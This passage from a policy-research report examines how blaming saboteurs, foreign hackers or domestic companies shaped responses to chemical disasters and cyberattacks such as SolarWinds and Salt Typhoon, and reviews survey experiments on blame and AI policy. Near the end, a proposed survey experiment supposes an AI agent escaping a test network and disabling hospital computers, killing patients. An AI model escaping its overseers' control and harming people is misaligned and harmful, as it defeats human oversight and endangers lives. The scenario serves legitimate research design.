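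The sabotage story probably failed to change the law because American legislators were thinking about plants in their own districts. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985 that plant leaked a different toxic chemical, and more than 130 people went to hospital. Union Carbide did not blame that leak on a saboteur, so supporters of the law could cite a domestic accident with an undisputed culprit. States such as New Jersey had also already passed disclosure laws that Congress could learn from.

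The timing also limits what Bhopal can prove about re-attribution. Congress had done most of its work on the disclosure law before Union Carbide made its full sabotage accusation. But in 1990, two years after Kalelkar's paper, Congress created the Chemical Safety Board and ordered the EPA to write the accident-prevention rules that became the Risk Management Program. Bhopal was not the only reason, since an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers the year before. Still, the sabotage claim had evidently not persuaded Congress that the chemical industry was safe enough.

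### From safer plants to guarded plants

After September 11, 2001, officials worried that terrorists might attack chemical plants. Nobody had done so in the United States, so officials were imagining a different culprit without any new evidence about a past disaster. The disaster they imagined was much the same as before, because a chlorine tank would release the same cloud over the same neighbourhood whether a valve failed or somebody blew a hole in it.

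The culprit still makes a difference to which precautions seem sensible.

| Precaution | Against an accident | Against an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller stocks or less dangerous chemicals | Useful | Useful |
| Independent safety audits | Useful | Little use |
| Fences, guards and background checks | Little use | Useful |
| Public information about what a plant holds | Useful to residents and firefighters | Possibly useful to the attacker |

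Safer plant design is the only precaution in the table that clearly helps in both cases, and for a while it gained the most support. Within weeks of the attacks, the Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, DC, stopped using tank cars of liquid chlorine and switched to a form of bleach. In October 2001 Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill that would have required the most dangerous plants to adopt safer designs where practicable and to improve their security. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002.

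The chemical industry then lobbied hard against the bill. It accepted the need for better security but did not want officials to choose its chemicals and processes. Some of its arguments were reasonable, since a substitute chemical can create new dangers and a smaller stock may mean more frequent deliveries by road. Several Republicans who had voted for the bill in committee withdrew their support, and the bill never reached a vote in the full Senate.

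When Congress finally acted in 2006, it gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security. Plants with certain chemicals had to assess their vulnerability and submit a security plan. The law barred the department from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular security measure, so officials could not require plants to use safer chemicals. In 2009 the House, by then under Democratic control, passed a bill that would have let the government require safer methods at some plants, but the Senate never voted on it.

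Fear of attackers therefore led to more regulation, but of a different kind. A security department took over part of a problem that had belonged to an environmental one, and most of the new rules were about keeping people out. Safer design would have worked against terrorists as well as accidents, so the industry's opposition is a better explanation than the choice of culprit for why proposals for it failed. But blaming attackers made it possible to regulate the plants by tightening security, without changing what was inside them. Tighter security would hardly have been a plausible response to an accident.

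The same fear reversed the policy on information. After Bhopal, Congress had treated secrecy as part of the danger. By 1999, two years before the September 11 attacks, it was worried enough about terrorists to restrict access to companies' estimates of what a major release would do to their neighbours, though people could still see them in government reading rooms. The EPA made a similar argument in 2019 when it repealed the duty to give chemical hazard information to anyone who asked, quoting another agency's 2016 warning that the information "could assist terrorists in selecting targets". But when the EPA postponed the rule containing that duty in 2017, it said it had not concluded that the rule would increase such risks.

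Supporters of safer design have also adjusted their arguments. They campaigned on accidents after Bhopal, on terrorism after 2001, on both in the 2012 petition, and on accidents again after West. They wanted roughly the same policy throughout, as the sceptics would expect, although people can honestly give several reasons for a policy that protects against several dangers.

The regulation of ammonium nitrate shows what can go wrong when agencies guard against different culprits. The Department of Homeland Security listed the chemical, the main ingredient of the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb, because bombers might steal it. The EPA left it off the list of chemicals covered by its accident rules. The company at West stored far more than Homeland Security's reporting threshold but had not reported it. Even if it had, the department would have asked how the company kept thieves out, and could not have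 ordered it to replace the wooden bins.

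## Cyberattacks with two culprits: the foreign attacker and the software maker

Unlike the chemical-plant cases, cyberattacks often involve a foreign rival that a government might want to outbuild. They usually have a domestic culprit as well, because a foreign hacker needs a weakness to exploit. A software company may have left a flaw in its product, a customer may not have installed a patch, or an intelligence agency may have found a weakness and kept it secret. It is reasonable to blame both the hacker and whoever left the opening, so a government could respond to the same attack by building up its cyber forces, regulating software, or both.

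### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998 hackers broke into at least 11 US military computer systems while about 2,000 Marines were on their way to the Gulf for a possible confrontation with Iraq. According to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2023), officials suspected Iraq because the hackers had reached logistics systems that the military needed to deploy its forces and had come through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. After three weeks, investigators found two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager who had been guiding them. The teenagers had used a flaw in Solaris, an operating system made by Sun Microsystems.

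The culprit changed before the government had settled its policy, so this re-attribution is more informative than the arson finding in West, Texas. The response continued after Iraq was no longer the suspect. In May, President Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, which authorised the FBI to expand a new centre for investigating such attacks. Officials worried that if teenagers could carry out these attacks, a determined state could do much worse.

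However, much of the policy was already being developed. A military exercise had exposed similar weaknesses in 1997, and a presidential commission had made its recommendations that October. Michael Vatis, the centre's first director, told the National Security Archive that the FBI had set it up in February, during the intrusions. The directive relied mostly on voluntary cooperation from companies and imposed no new duties on Sun.

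### WannaCry and the stolen exploit

On May 12, 2017, a program called WannaCry began locking computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. It spread using an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly written the exploit to break into Microsoft Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published it in April.

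Several parties could be blamed. North Korean hackers had released the program, the NSA had reportedly kept the flaw secret for more than five years before losing the exploit, and Microsoft had written the faulty code. Many victims had failed to install a patch that Microsoft had issued two months before the attack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put much of the blame on governments that stockpile flaws, and compared the theft of the exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the military.

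The White House dealt with the complaint about the NSA first. American agencies already had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a company about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. In November 2017 the White House published the rules for this process. The rules name the agencies that take part and require them to weigh a flaw's intelligence value against factors such as how many people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw.

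This was a mild restraint. The NSA continued to run the process, and agencies can leave out some flaws covered by agreements with contractors or foreign partners. Within a week of the attack, senators had introduced a bill to put the process into law. Congress never passed it, though it later required annual reports. In the 2023 fiscal year, the government disclosed 39 flaws but did not publish how many it kept secret.

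The official accusation against North Korea came a month after the rules. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017) reports that Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, made it in a newspaper article that December. In September 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer and imposed sanctions on him and his employer. As Bossert acknowledged, the United States could do little more because North Korea was already under heavy sanctions.

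Security companies suspected North Korea within days of the attack, so the people who wanted to restrain the NSA could have blamed a foreign culprit instead. That counts slightly against the claim. But the U.S. government was judging its own conduct, as it was after Castle Bravo, and again it did not restrict itself much. It also imposed no new duties on Microsoft.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software called Orion that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in Orion's updates. Up to 18,000 customers installed them, and the Russians then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. At a congressional hearing in February 2021, the company's executives had to explain the use of the password "solarwinds123", which had been visible online. Nobody showed that the Russians had used the password,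 but it made SolarWinds look careless.

In April 2021 President Biden formally blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack, expelled 10 diplomats, imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks from buying new Russian government debt. These measures were also a response to election interference. Congress had by then given $650 million to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks.

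Biden's executive order of May 2021 targeted software makers through the government's power as a customer, so it did not need a new law. Companies that sold software to federal agencies would have to develop it securely, and officials later required them to attest in writing that they did. The order also created a Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents. Biden signed it five days after criminals forced the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply for the East Coast, to shut down, but officials had been working on it since SolarWinds.

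The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. SolarWinds replied that the SEC was punishing the victim of a Russian attack. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case. Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that claims about a security statement survived. The judge rejected the claims about the company's first reports of the attack and did not accept that the rules on accounting controls covered cybersecurity.

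The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On November 20 the SEC dropped the case permanently. The only condition, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), was that the defendants give up any claims against the government arising from the lawsuit. The SEC said in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it was using its discretion and was not necessarily taking a position on other cases. The suit had been weak since the judge's ruling, and the SEC had new leadership, so the dismissal can be explained without Russia's guilt.

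The rules for software suppliers weakened too. In June 2025 Trump cancelled a plan from late in Biden's term to make suppliers submit evidence for their attestations, and in January 2026 the White House budget office let agencies decide whether to ask for attestations at all. The sanctions on Russia lasted longer, but mostly because of the war in Ukraine.

### Microsoft's stolen key

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into Exchange Online, the company's email service. The key let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador in Beijing. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June because it paid Microsoft extra for detailed activity logs.

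The administration's public response to China was muted. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had just visited Beijing to repair relations, and when Microsoft named China in July, American officials at first declined to do so. Blinken later raised the matter with his Chinese counterpart, but the administration announced no sanctions over it. Edwards and colleagues' model of public blame would predict this if officials thought an accusation would hurt China very little.

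The Cyber Safety Review Board criticized Microsoft much more harshly, concluding in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it, but had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 after replacing them caused an outage. The company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, and it had taken months to correct a public explanation it no longer believed.

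An official body had put most of the blame on one domestic company, so if the claim is right, this should have been an excellent opportunity for regulation. But Congress passed no law. At a hearing in June 2024, Smith accepted responsibility for every failing the board had found. Some members of Congress also pressed him about Microsoft's business in China, which shifted the issue from the company's carelessness to its loyalty. Microsoft gave more customers free access to logs and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

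The lack of a suitable regulator probably explains this better than a lack of blame. The board could not fine anybody or demand documents, and no federal agency licensed cloud services. The government also depended on Microsoft's software, so it could not easily threaten to switch suppliers. In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating the next large Chinese intrusion.

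### Salt Typhoon and a duty that lasted ten months

That intrusion had become public in September 2024. A Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least nine American phone and internet companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted the phones of politicians including Trump, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). The hackers also reached systems the companies used for court-ordered wiretaps.

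The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the companies, required them to secure their networks. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) describes this as an explicit response to Salt Typhoon. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel had circulated a draft in December 2024, and the announcement named only one country, China, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC Chair Addresses Cybersecurity Says CALEA Requires Network Vigilance* (2024). She argued that the United States needed updated rules to make sure state-sponsored attacks failed.

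The FCC adopted the ruling on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump took office. The FCC based it on a 1994 law, CALEA, that requires phone companies to make wiretaps possible. Under the law, a company must ensure that anyone intercepting calls within its "switching premises" has lawful authority. The FCC reasoned that a company could not ensure this without also keeping hackers out, so the law already required it to protect its network. A company that kept default passwords or failed to fix known flaws would probably be breaking the law. The FCC also proposed detailed rules that would have made phone companies, broadcasters, satellite operators and others write and follow cybersecurity plans.

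In February, three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. On November 20, the day the SEC dropped the SolarWinds suit, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw the ruling and abandon the proposed rules. The new chairman, Brendan Carr, had opposed the ruling in January. The majority set out its reasons in the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

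Some of the reasons were legal. The majority argued that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through detailed rules, which the agency had not yet made, and that the duty applied to switching premises, not a company's whole network. It also held that interception means capturing a call or message as it travels, whereas measures such as stronger passwords also protect stored data.

The majority also thought the ruling was bad policy because it did not tell companies which flaws to fix first, it made the same demands of small companies as large ones, and the FCC had adopted it without giving the public a chance to comment. Meanwhile, companies had voluntarily agreed to repair flaws faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about threats. The industry associations said in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) that the ruling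 had only made it harder to keep networks safe.

The point about switching premises has some force, since those words are in the law. But the FCC could have answered the complaints about vagueness and public comment by going ahead with the proposed rules, and it withdrew those too. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (Gomez, 2025), the dissenting commissioner says she suggested a bipartisan process to improve them and the majority declined. The majority also called Salt Typhoon a sophisticated attack by a foreign state, while acknowledging that the hackers had used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The basic precautions in the January ruling were aimed at such weaknesses.

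The voluntary promises are hard to check. The order attributes many of the improvements to "some carriers", and its main source for these improvements is the industry's own letter.

The response to China was also uneven. In January 2025 Biden's Treasury Department sanctioned a Chinese company that it said was directly involved. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that Trump's officials later planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security but halted them to protect a trade truce. By December 2025 the administration had not publicly responded to China over Salt Typhoon, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). For a time, then, Trump's government neither punished the attacker nor regulated the companies that had let it in.

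The US government kept restricting Chinese technology companies, though not consistently. Early in 2026, Reuters reported that officials had shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in data centres, and had put off a ban on selling TP-Link routers (The Standard, *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*). In August, House investigators found that three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment and data-centre space in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*).

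By then the FCC had tightened its own restrictions. In July it voted to bar new sales of devices containing key hardware from listed Chinese companies (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026). On November 19 it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, 2026). The second measure had at least partly a different purpose, since *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as a way to prevent scam calls.

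### Did each culprit get its own response?

One reading of these cases is that two kinds of blame produce two separate responses.

| Case | Aimed at the attacker | Aimed at the maker or operator | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Criminal charges and sanctions | Published rules for disclosing flaws | Congress required annual reports on disclosure |
| SolarWinds | Expulsions and sanctions | Rules for federal software suppliers, and the SEC's suit | The sanctions grew because of Ukraine, attestations became optional and the SEC dropped its suit |
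| Exchange Online | Diplomatic complaints | The review board's criticism, followed by voluntary changes at Microsoft | The government dismissed the board's members |
| Salt Typhoon | Sanctions on one company, and restrictions on Chinese technology companies | The FCC's security duty | Further sanctions stalled, some restrictions grew and the FCC withdrew the duty |

The government acted against both culprits in all four cases, but the agencies' different powers explain this more simply than two kinds of public anger do. When several agencies respond to one event, each tends to act against whichever culprit it has power over. The Treasury Department can freeze a foreign hacker's assets, which the FCC can't do. The FCC can impose duties on an American phone company, but not on the Chinese intelligence services.

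The measures against attackers also give little support to the claim that blaming a rival leads a country to build faster, because sanctions, expulsions and criminal charges punish an enemy without building anything. Keeping Chinese equipment out of American networks is as hard to classify as an export control.

In December 2024 Congress provided about $3 billion to help mostly small and rural phone companies replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. It had set up the programme years earlier without enough money, and the Salt Typhoon hacks helped supporters get the rest. But the hackers had largely exploited equipment from American companies such as Cisco, so blaming China helped fund a remedy that was ready but did not fit the attack very well.

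Better evidence of acceleration came in July 2025, when Congress provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations as part of a package for American forces in the Indo-Pacific. After Salt Typhoon, Mike Waltz, soon to be Trump's national security adviser, had called for the country to go on the offensive. But competition with China gave Congress many other reasons to spend the money. The government also weakened CISA, one of its main defensive agencies, which lost more than a third of its staff the same year, according to Axios.

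### Does a foreign enemy make regulation easier?

Blaming a rival could also speed up regulation, because security rules are easier to defend when a foreign state is exploiting their absence. Rosenworcel made this argument for the FCC's ruling, and the binding duty came less than four months after news of the attack.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, with no attacker involved, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The House held a hearing, but Congress imposed no new duties on software makers. The Salt Typhoon attack on phone companies became public two months later, under the same president, and led to regulation, at least briefly. The responses differed partly because the FCC already had a law it could try to apply to phone companies, while no regulator had similar authority over CrowdStrike.

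But governments can punish a company without first naming a foreign culprit. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had failed to repair a known flaw. Equifax agreed to a settlement of up to $700 million in July 2019, before the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft in February 2020.

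Naming the rival can also help a company resist regulation. SolarWinds cited Russia's guilt in its defense against the SEC. The phone companies told the FCC that state-backed hackers had "unlimited resources" and that private companies could not defend themselves alone. That may well be true of a determined intelligence service, but it is a weak excuse for not fixing known flaws.

Blame did not decide the direction of policy in the FCC's dispute. If it had, the officials who stressed China would have wanted to build and those who stressed the phone companies would have wanted rules, but nearly everybody stressed China. Gomez wrote that the Chinese Communist Party would not hesitate to act aggressively, and concluded that companies needed enforceable duties. Carr described a decades-long history of attacks by foreign adversaries, and concluded that the FCC should exclude Chinese equipment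 and cooperate with American companies. Gomez and Carr disagreed about whether regulation works, as Democrats and Republicans on the FCC do on many issues besides China.

In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill in response to Salt Typhoon. It would give a working group of officials and companies 18 months to write voluntary security practices. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, quotes Cruz as saying that foreign adversaries are increasingly attacking American networks, and that "rigid federal mandates" quickly go out of date. Starks also reports that some cyber officials blame public apathy for the lack of momentum behind telecom security rules. If they are right, there may not have been enough anger at either culprit to change policy.

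A warning about foreign spies had not led to regulation before the attack either. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA warned that hackers anywhere in the world could easily compromise American phone networks. Gallagher reports that CISA kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden, whose office received a briefing in 2023, says that if CISA had published the report in 2022, Congress would have had time to require security standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks.

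That is possible, but the report alone would probably not have been enough. A former official said the hackers used one of the weaknesses the report identified, in an old system that phone networks use to communicate with each other, for some early reconnaissance. But that official and another said the hackers did not use it to break in. Congress would have needed to pass broader standards over the industry's objections, and it still has not done so two years after a real attack.

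### Which measures lasted?

The record since January 2025 also suggests that governments withdraw rules for domestic companies sooner than measures against foreign ones. The review board lost its members in the administration's first days. On the same day in November 2025, the SEC dropped its suit and the FCC ended the duty it had imposed. The rule on software attestations became optional two months later.

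Trade talks also stalled measures against China, namely the planned sanctions and several technology restrictions, some of which officials had been working on long before the truce. But these were mostly proposals that the administration had never adopted, whereas the FCC's duty was already in force when it was withdrawn. By late 2026 the FCC was adding restrictions on Chinese companies, while the main new bill for American phone companies contained no mandatory standards.

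One reason may be that the two kinds of measure face different opposition. Beijing's objections matter most when Washington wants something from China, such as the rare-earth exports it agreed to continue under the truce. A restriction shelved during talks can return when they end. American phone companies consistently oppose mandatory standards, and their associations began working against the FCC's ruling within five weeks.

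However, almost all the withdrawals happened under one administration that was cutting regulations in many fields, including those for chemical plants. Under Biden, the software rules survived for more than three years and became stricter. The published process for disclosing flaws is an exception to this pattern, since it came from Trump's first administration and bound the government's own agencies. It placed no requirements on software companies, which had wanted the government to disclose more flaws, so they had no reason to lobby against it.

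## What surveys and experiments show about blame and policy preferences

Nearly everyone in the dispute over American phone networks blamed China, so it offers no evidence of how people would have reacted to a different culprit. A survey experiment can test this because the researcher writes the accusation and randomly assigns who reads it. Political scientists have run many such experiments on cyberattacks and terrorism, but most measure support for retaliation, and someone can want revenge on a country without wanting to build a technology faster.

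### Does it matter which country is accused?

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between responses to imagined cyberattacks on the United States. The scenarios varied the suspected country, how certain the government was of its guilt, the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation. *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, an account of the study from Shandler's university, Georgia Tech, describes a typical pair of attacks, one that intelligence agencies are 70% certain came from China and another that they are 40% certain came from Britain.

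Support for retaliation fell as certainty about who was responsible fell, and the researchers estimated that a government needs to be about 60% sure to have public support. The threshold depended on the suspect, and at 50% certainty people were more willing to retaliate against China than against Britain. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. The researchers conclude that when evidence is incomplete, people rely on what they already think of a country.

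This is the best experimental evidence that a culprit's nationality matters even when the evidence against each country is equally strong. The reason is less clear. People may be just as angry at Britain but spare it because attacking an ally would have serious consequences. The response options were also all forms of retaliation, so the study cannot show whether blaming China makes people want to build more or regulate less.

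In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) varied how directly a rival was involved in an attack. They told 735 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among American soldiers and local civilians. Depending on the version, the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no known sponsor. Of the cadets who read about the Iranian army, 27% chose a physical attack on Iran as the best response, compared with only 7% of those who read about the Iranian-sponsored insurgents, although 71% of the latter group thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran.

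A rival can therefore avoid much of the retaliation by acting through others, even when most people can see the connection. Sukin and Hedgecock note that scholars worry about armed forces using AI to shift blame in a similar way. Cadets tend to be more hawkish than civilians, so the percentages may not apply to the public. But civilians also seem to care who attacks them. In an experiment by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, cited by Sukin and Hedgecock, Americans were more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack by a state or a terrorist organisation than for one by unaffiliated individuals.

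### Certainty, deaths and anger

In an earlier survey experiment, *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied whether an attack was physical or digital, how much damage it did, how certain the government was about the culprit, and how long it took to find out. Late discovery and uncertain attribution both reduced support for retaliation, but the scale of the attack made no detectable difference. If the same is true of AI incidents, a small attack with an obvious culprit could provoke more anger at a rival than a much larger one that investigators take a year to explain.

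The SolarWinds hack was slow to emerge and hard for the public to picture, and Americans' reaction was fairly restrained. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports a poll of 2,500 people soon after the news broke, when senior officials had already blamed Russia. Asked for their preferred response, 42% chose an offensive one, digital or physical, and 42% chose sanctions. When asked about a similar theft of personal data by Russian-sponsored intruders who had physically broken in, more than two thirds wanted an offensive response. The rival was the same in both questions, so the difference must come from the kind of attack.

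Deaths seem to matter too, despite Hedgecock and Sukin's result. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Participants watched a realistic television report of a digital or conventional terrorist attack, except for a control group that saw no report. The terrorists either derailed a train, killing seven passengers, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Participants then rated their support for cyberattacks and missile strikes against the attacker from 1 to 6.

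Support for retaliation was about 0.4 points lower after the digital theft than after the conventional attack that killed people. After a digital attack that killed people, it was about as high as after the conventional one. The difference came mostly from Britain and Israel, and the Americans' answers did not vary much. But each group had only about 120 Americans, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect among them. Political views mattered at least as much as the attack. Support for retaliation rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each step to the right on a seven-point political scale.

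Shandler and colleagues think anger, not anxiety, connects the attack to the wish for retaliation. People who saw an attack were angrier than the control group, and angrier people wanted more retaliation. But the researchers did not randomly assign anger, so something else about angry people could explain why they wanted more retaliation. The control group also wanted retaliation as much as people who saw the deadly attacks did, apparently because its members imagined the worst when asked about an attack they had not seen.

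The news reports did not identify the attacker, so the participants were angry without knowing whom to blame. Shandler and colleagues cite research showing that angry people will support punishing outsiders who only resemble a culprit. After an AI attack by unknown hackers, a country that the public already distrusts could therefore become a target before investigators accuse it.

Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, tested whether victims name a culprit more confidently than onlookers. They had 402 American adults read about a terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties, either in their own country or in a foreign one. Intelligence and media reports always pointed to an invented group called the Sons of Freedom, but only some versions said the group had claimed the attack. When nobody had claimed it, 51% of participants whose own country was attacked blamed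 the group with at least some confidence, compared with 34% of onlookers. When the group had claimed it, the gap disappeared.

Anger was the main feeling of 33% of the people in the target country and 20% of the onlookers. Pischedda and colleagues estimate that anger accounted for about a quarter of the difference in blame. Each version had only about 100 readers, so the true difference in blame could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. Still, the victims were surer than the onlookers of what the same evidence meant. This suggests that blame would be slow to shift after a real attack, since victims may settle on a foreign culprit early and then discount evidence that points elsewhere.

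It is unclear how much a suspect's denial helps. *Denying the Obvious* found that a denial made the public less keen to escalate even when the culprit's guilt was obvious. But in an earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon about an explosion at a NATO base, it made no significant difference whether Russia claimed or denied responsibility.

### What people say about AI

Experiments on AI policy have mostly varied the arguments and proposals people read, not who was blamed. In the best known of the older ones, GovAI's 2019 experiment on an arms race with China, only the plain warning about the risk of war had much effect on support for military AI. The article urging the country to stay ahead of China may have had little effect because all participants, including those who read no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. They may already have been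 thinking about falling behind.

The successful warning quoted Elon Musk. Another article gave the same warning about war but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, and it had little effect. If the danger of war persuaded people, both articles should have worked, so the messenger or chance may partly explain the result.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in seven countries in December 2025, in which 14,239 people compared pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. This preference was about as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in policing and the workplace. That is a little surprising if thinking about enemies makes people want faster development, although the warfare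 questions did not accuse any country.

Pollsters who mention China frame the choice in quite different ways. In April 2026, Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters and found that most would accept America losing its lead in exchange for stricter rules. A similar poll in March 2025 found much the same when the tradeoff was less competitive American companies. It also found majorities for keeping the American lead and for slowing China's development. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% were not sure.

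Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults about the importance of American leadership in AI, without mentioning any drawbacks of leading. Overall, 43% called it extremely or very important, including 56% of those aged 65 and over but only 26% of those under 30. Another 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was. An attack by a Chinese AI system would therefore confirm what many Americans already believe about Chinese capabilities.

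Some groups that commission polls have a stake in the results. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that represents musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. More respondents supported guardrails and copyright protection than believed America should lead China in technology. But people can support all of these at once, so the results do not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

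The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. This margin is much larger than Napolitan's, partly because the alternative was so extreme. Support for banning a local data centre also depended on the alternative. It was 57% when the other option was to build one without AI-specific rules, but only 38% when the other option was to build one with safeguards.

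In every poll that compared stricter rules with weaker ones or none, more respondents favored the stricter rules, regardless of who funded the poll. But all these polls measured opinion in ordinary times, and none described a disaster and said who caused it. Opinion can also change quickly without a disaster. In Napolitan's polls, the share of voters who thought AI programs were good for America fell from 48% in July 2025 to 39% in March 2026, while the share who thought they were bad rose from 28% to 39%.

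### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies the culprit behind a single AI incident and measures support for both acceleration and regulation. The two closest studies on AI measure blame but not policy preferences, and neither includes a foreign attacker. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* measured how much people blamed an AI system and its user. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes a survey in which people rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as false health advice.

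In a reasonable version, every reader would learn that an AI agent escaped a company's test network and disabled the computers of 40 American hospitals for three days. They would also learn that 30 patients died and that nobody intended the harm. The rest of the story would vary as follows.

| Version | Who was testing the AI | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | A Chinese company | Managers ignored safety warnings |
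| Friendly country | A British company | Managers ignored safety warnings |
| Domestic maker | An American company | Managers ignored safety warnings |
| Technology | An American company | The company took every known precaution, but the AI behaved in a way nobody had foreseen |
| No culprit | Unknown | Investigators have not found the source |

The separate version for the technology is worth including because a single "maker-blamed" version could not show whether people respond differently when they blame the AI itself. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), a paper on the public desire to punish AI, lists as an open question whether people who blame an AI system let its developers escape blame. If they do, the domestic company might face fewer demands for regulation when the AI seems to have acted on its own.

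Afterwards, readers would say how far they agreed with three policies, in random order:

- The government should spend more to develop advanced AI faster.
- American companies should need a licence to release their most powerful models.
- The United States should seek an agreement with China on limits to dangerous AI.

The question about an agreement matters because a Chinese culprit could raise support for domestic licences while sharply reducing support for a treaty. Opinion could also move in either direction because voters are closely divided. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently.

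The licensing question would need more careful wording, because if 78% of readers already support safety rules before they hear about a disaster, support has little room to rise. A licence that delayed new models by a year would probably divide people more evenly. The question should also offer everyone the same alternative, because changing the alternative moved opinion on data centres by 19 points, and the effect of naming a culprit may be much smaller.

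A small effect needs a large sample. Suppose 50% of the people who read about the American company support faster development, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 55% among those who read about the Chinese one. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

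Five versions would therefore take about 7,800 people, far more than most of the experiments on cyberattacks and terrorism used but only about half as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. With groups of 100, as in the study of unclaimed attacks, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

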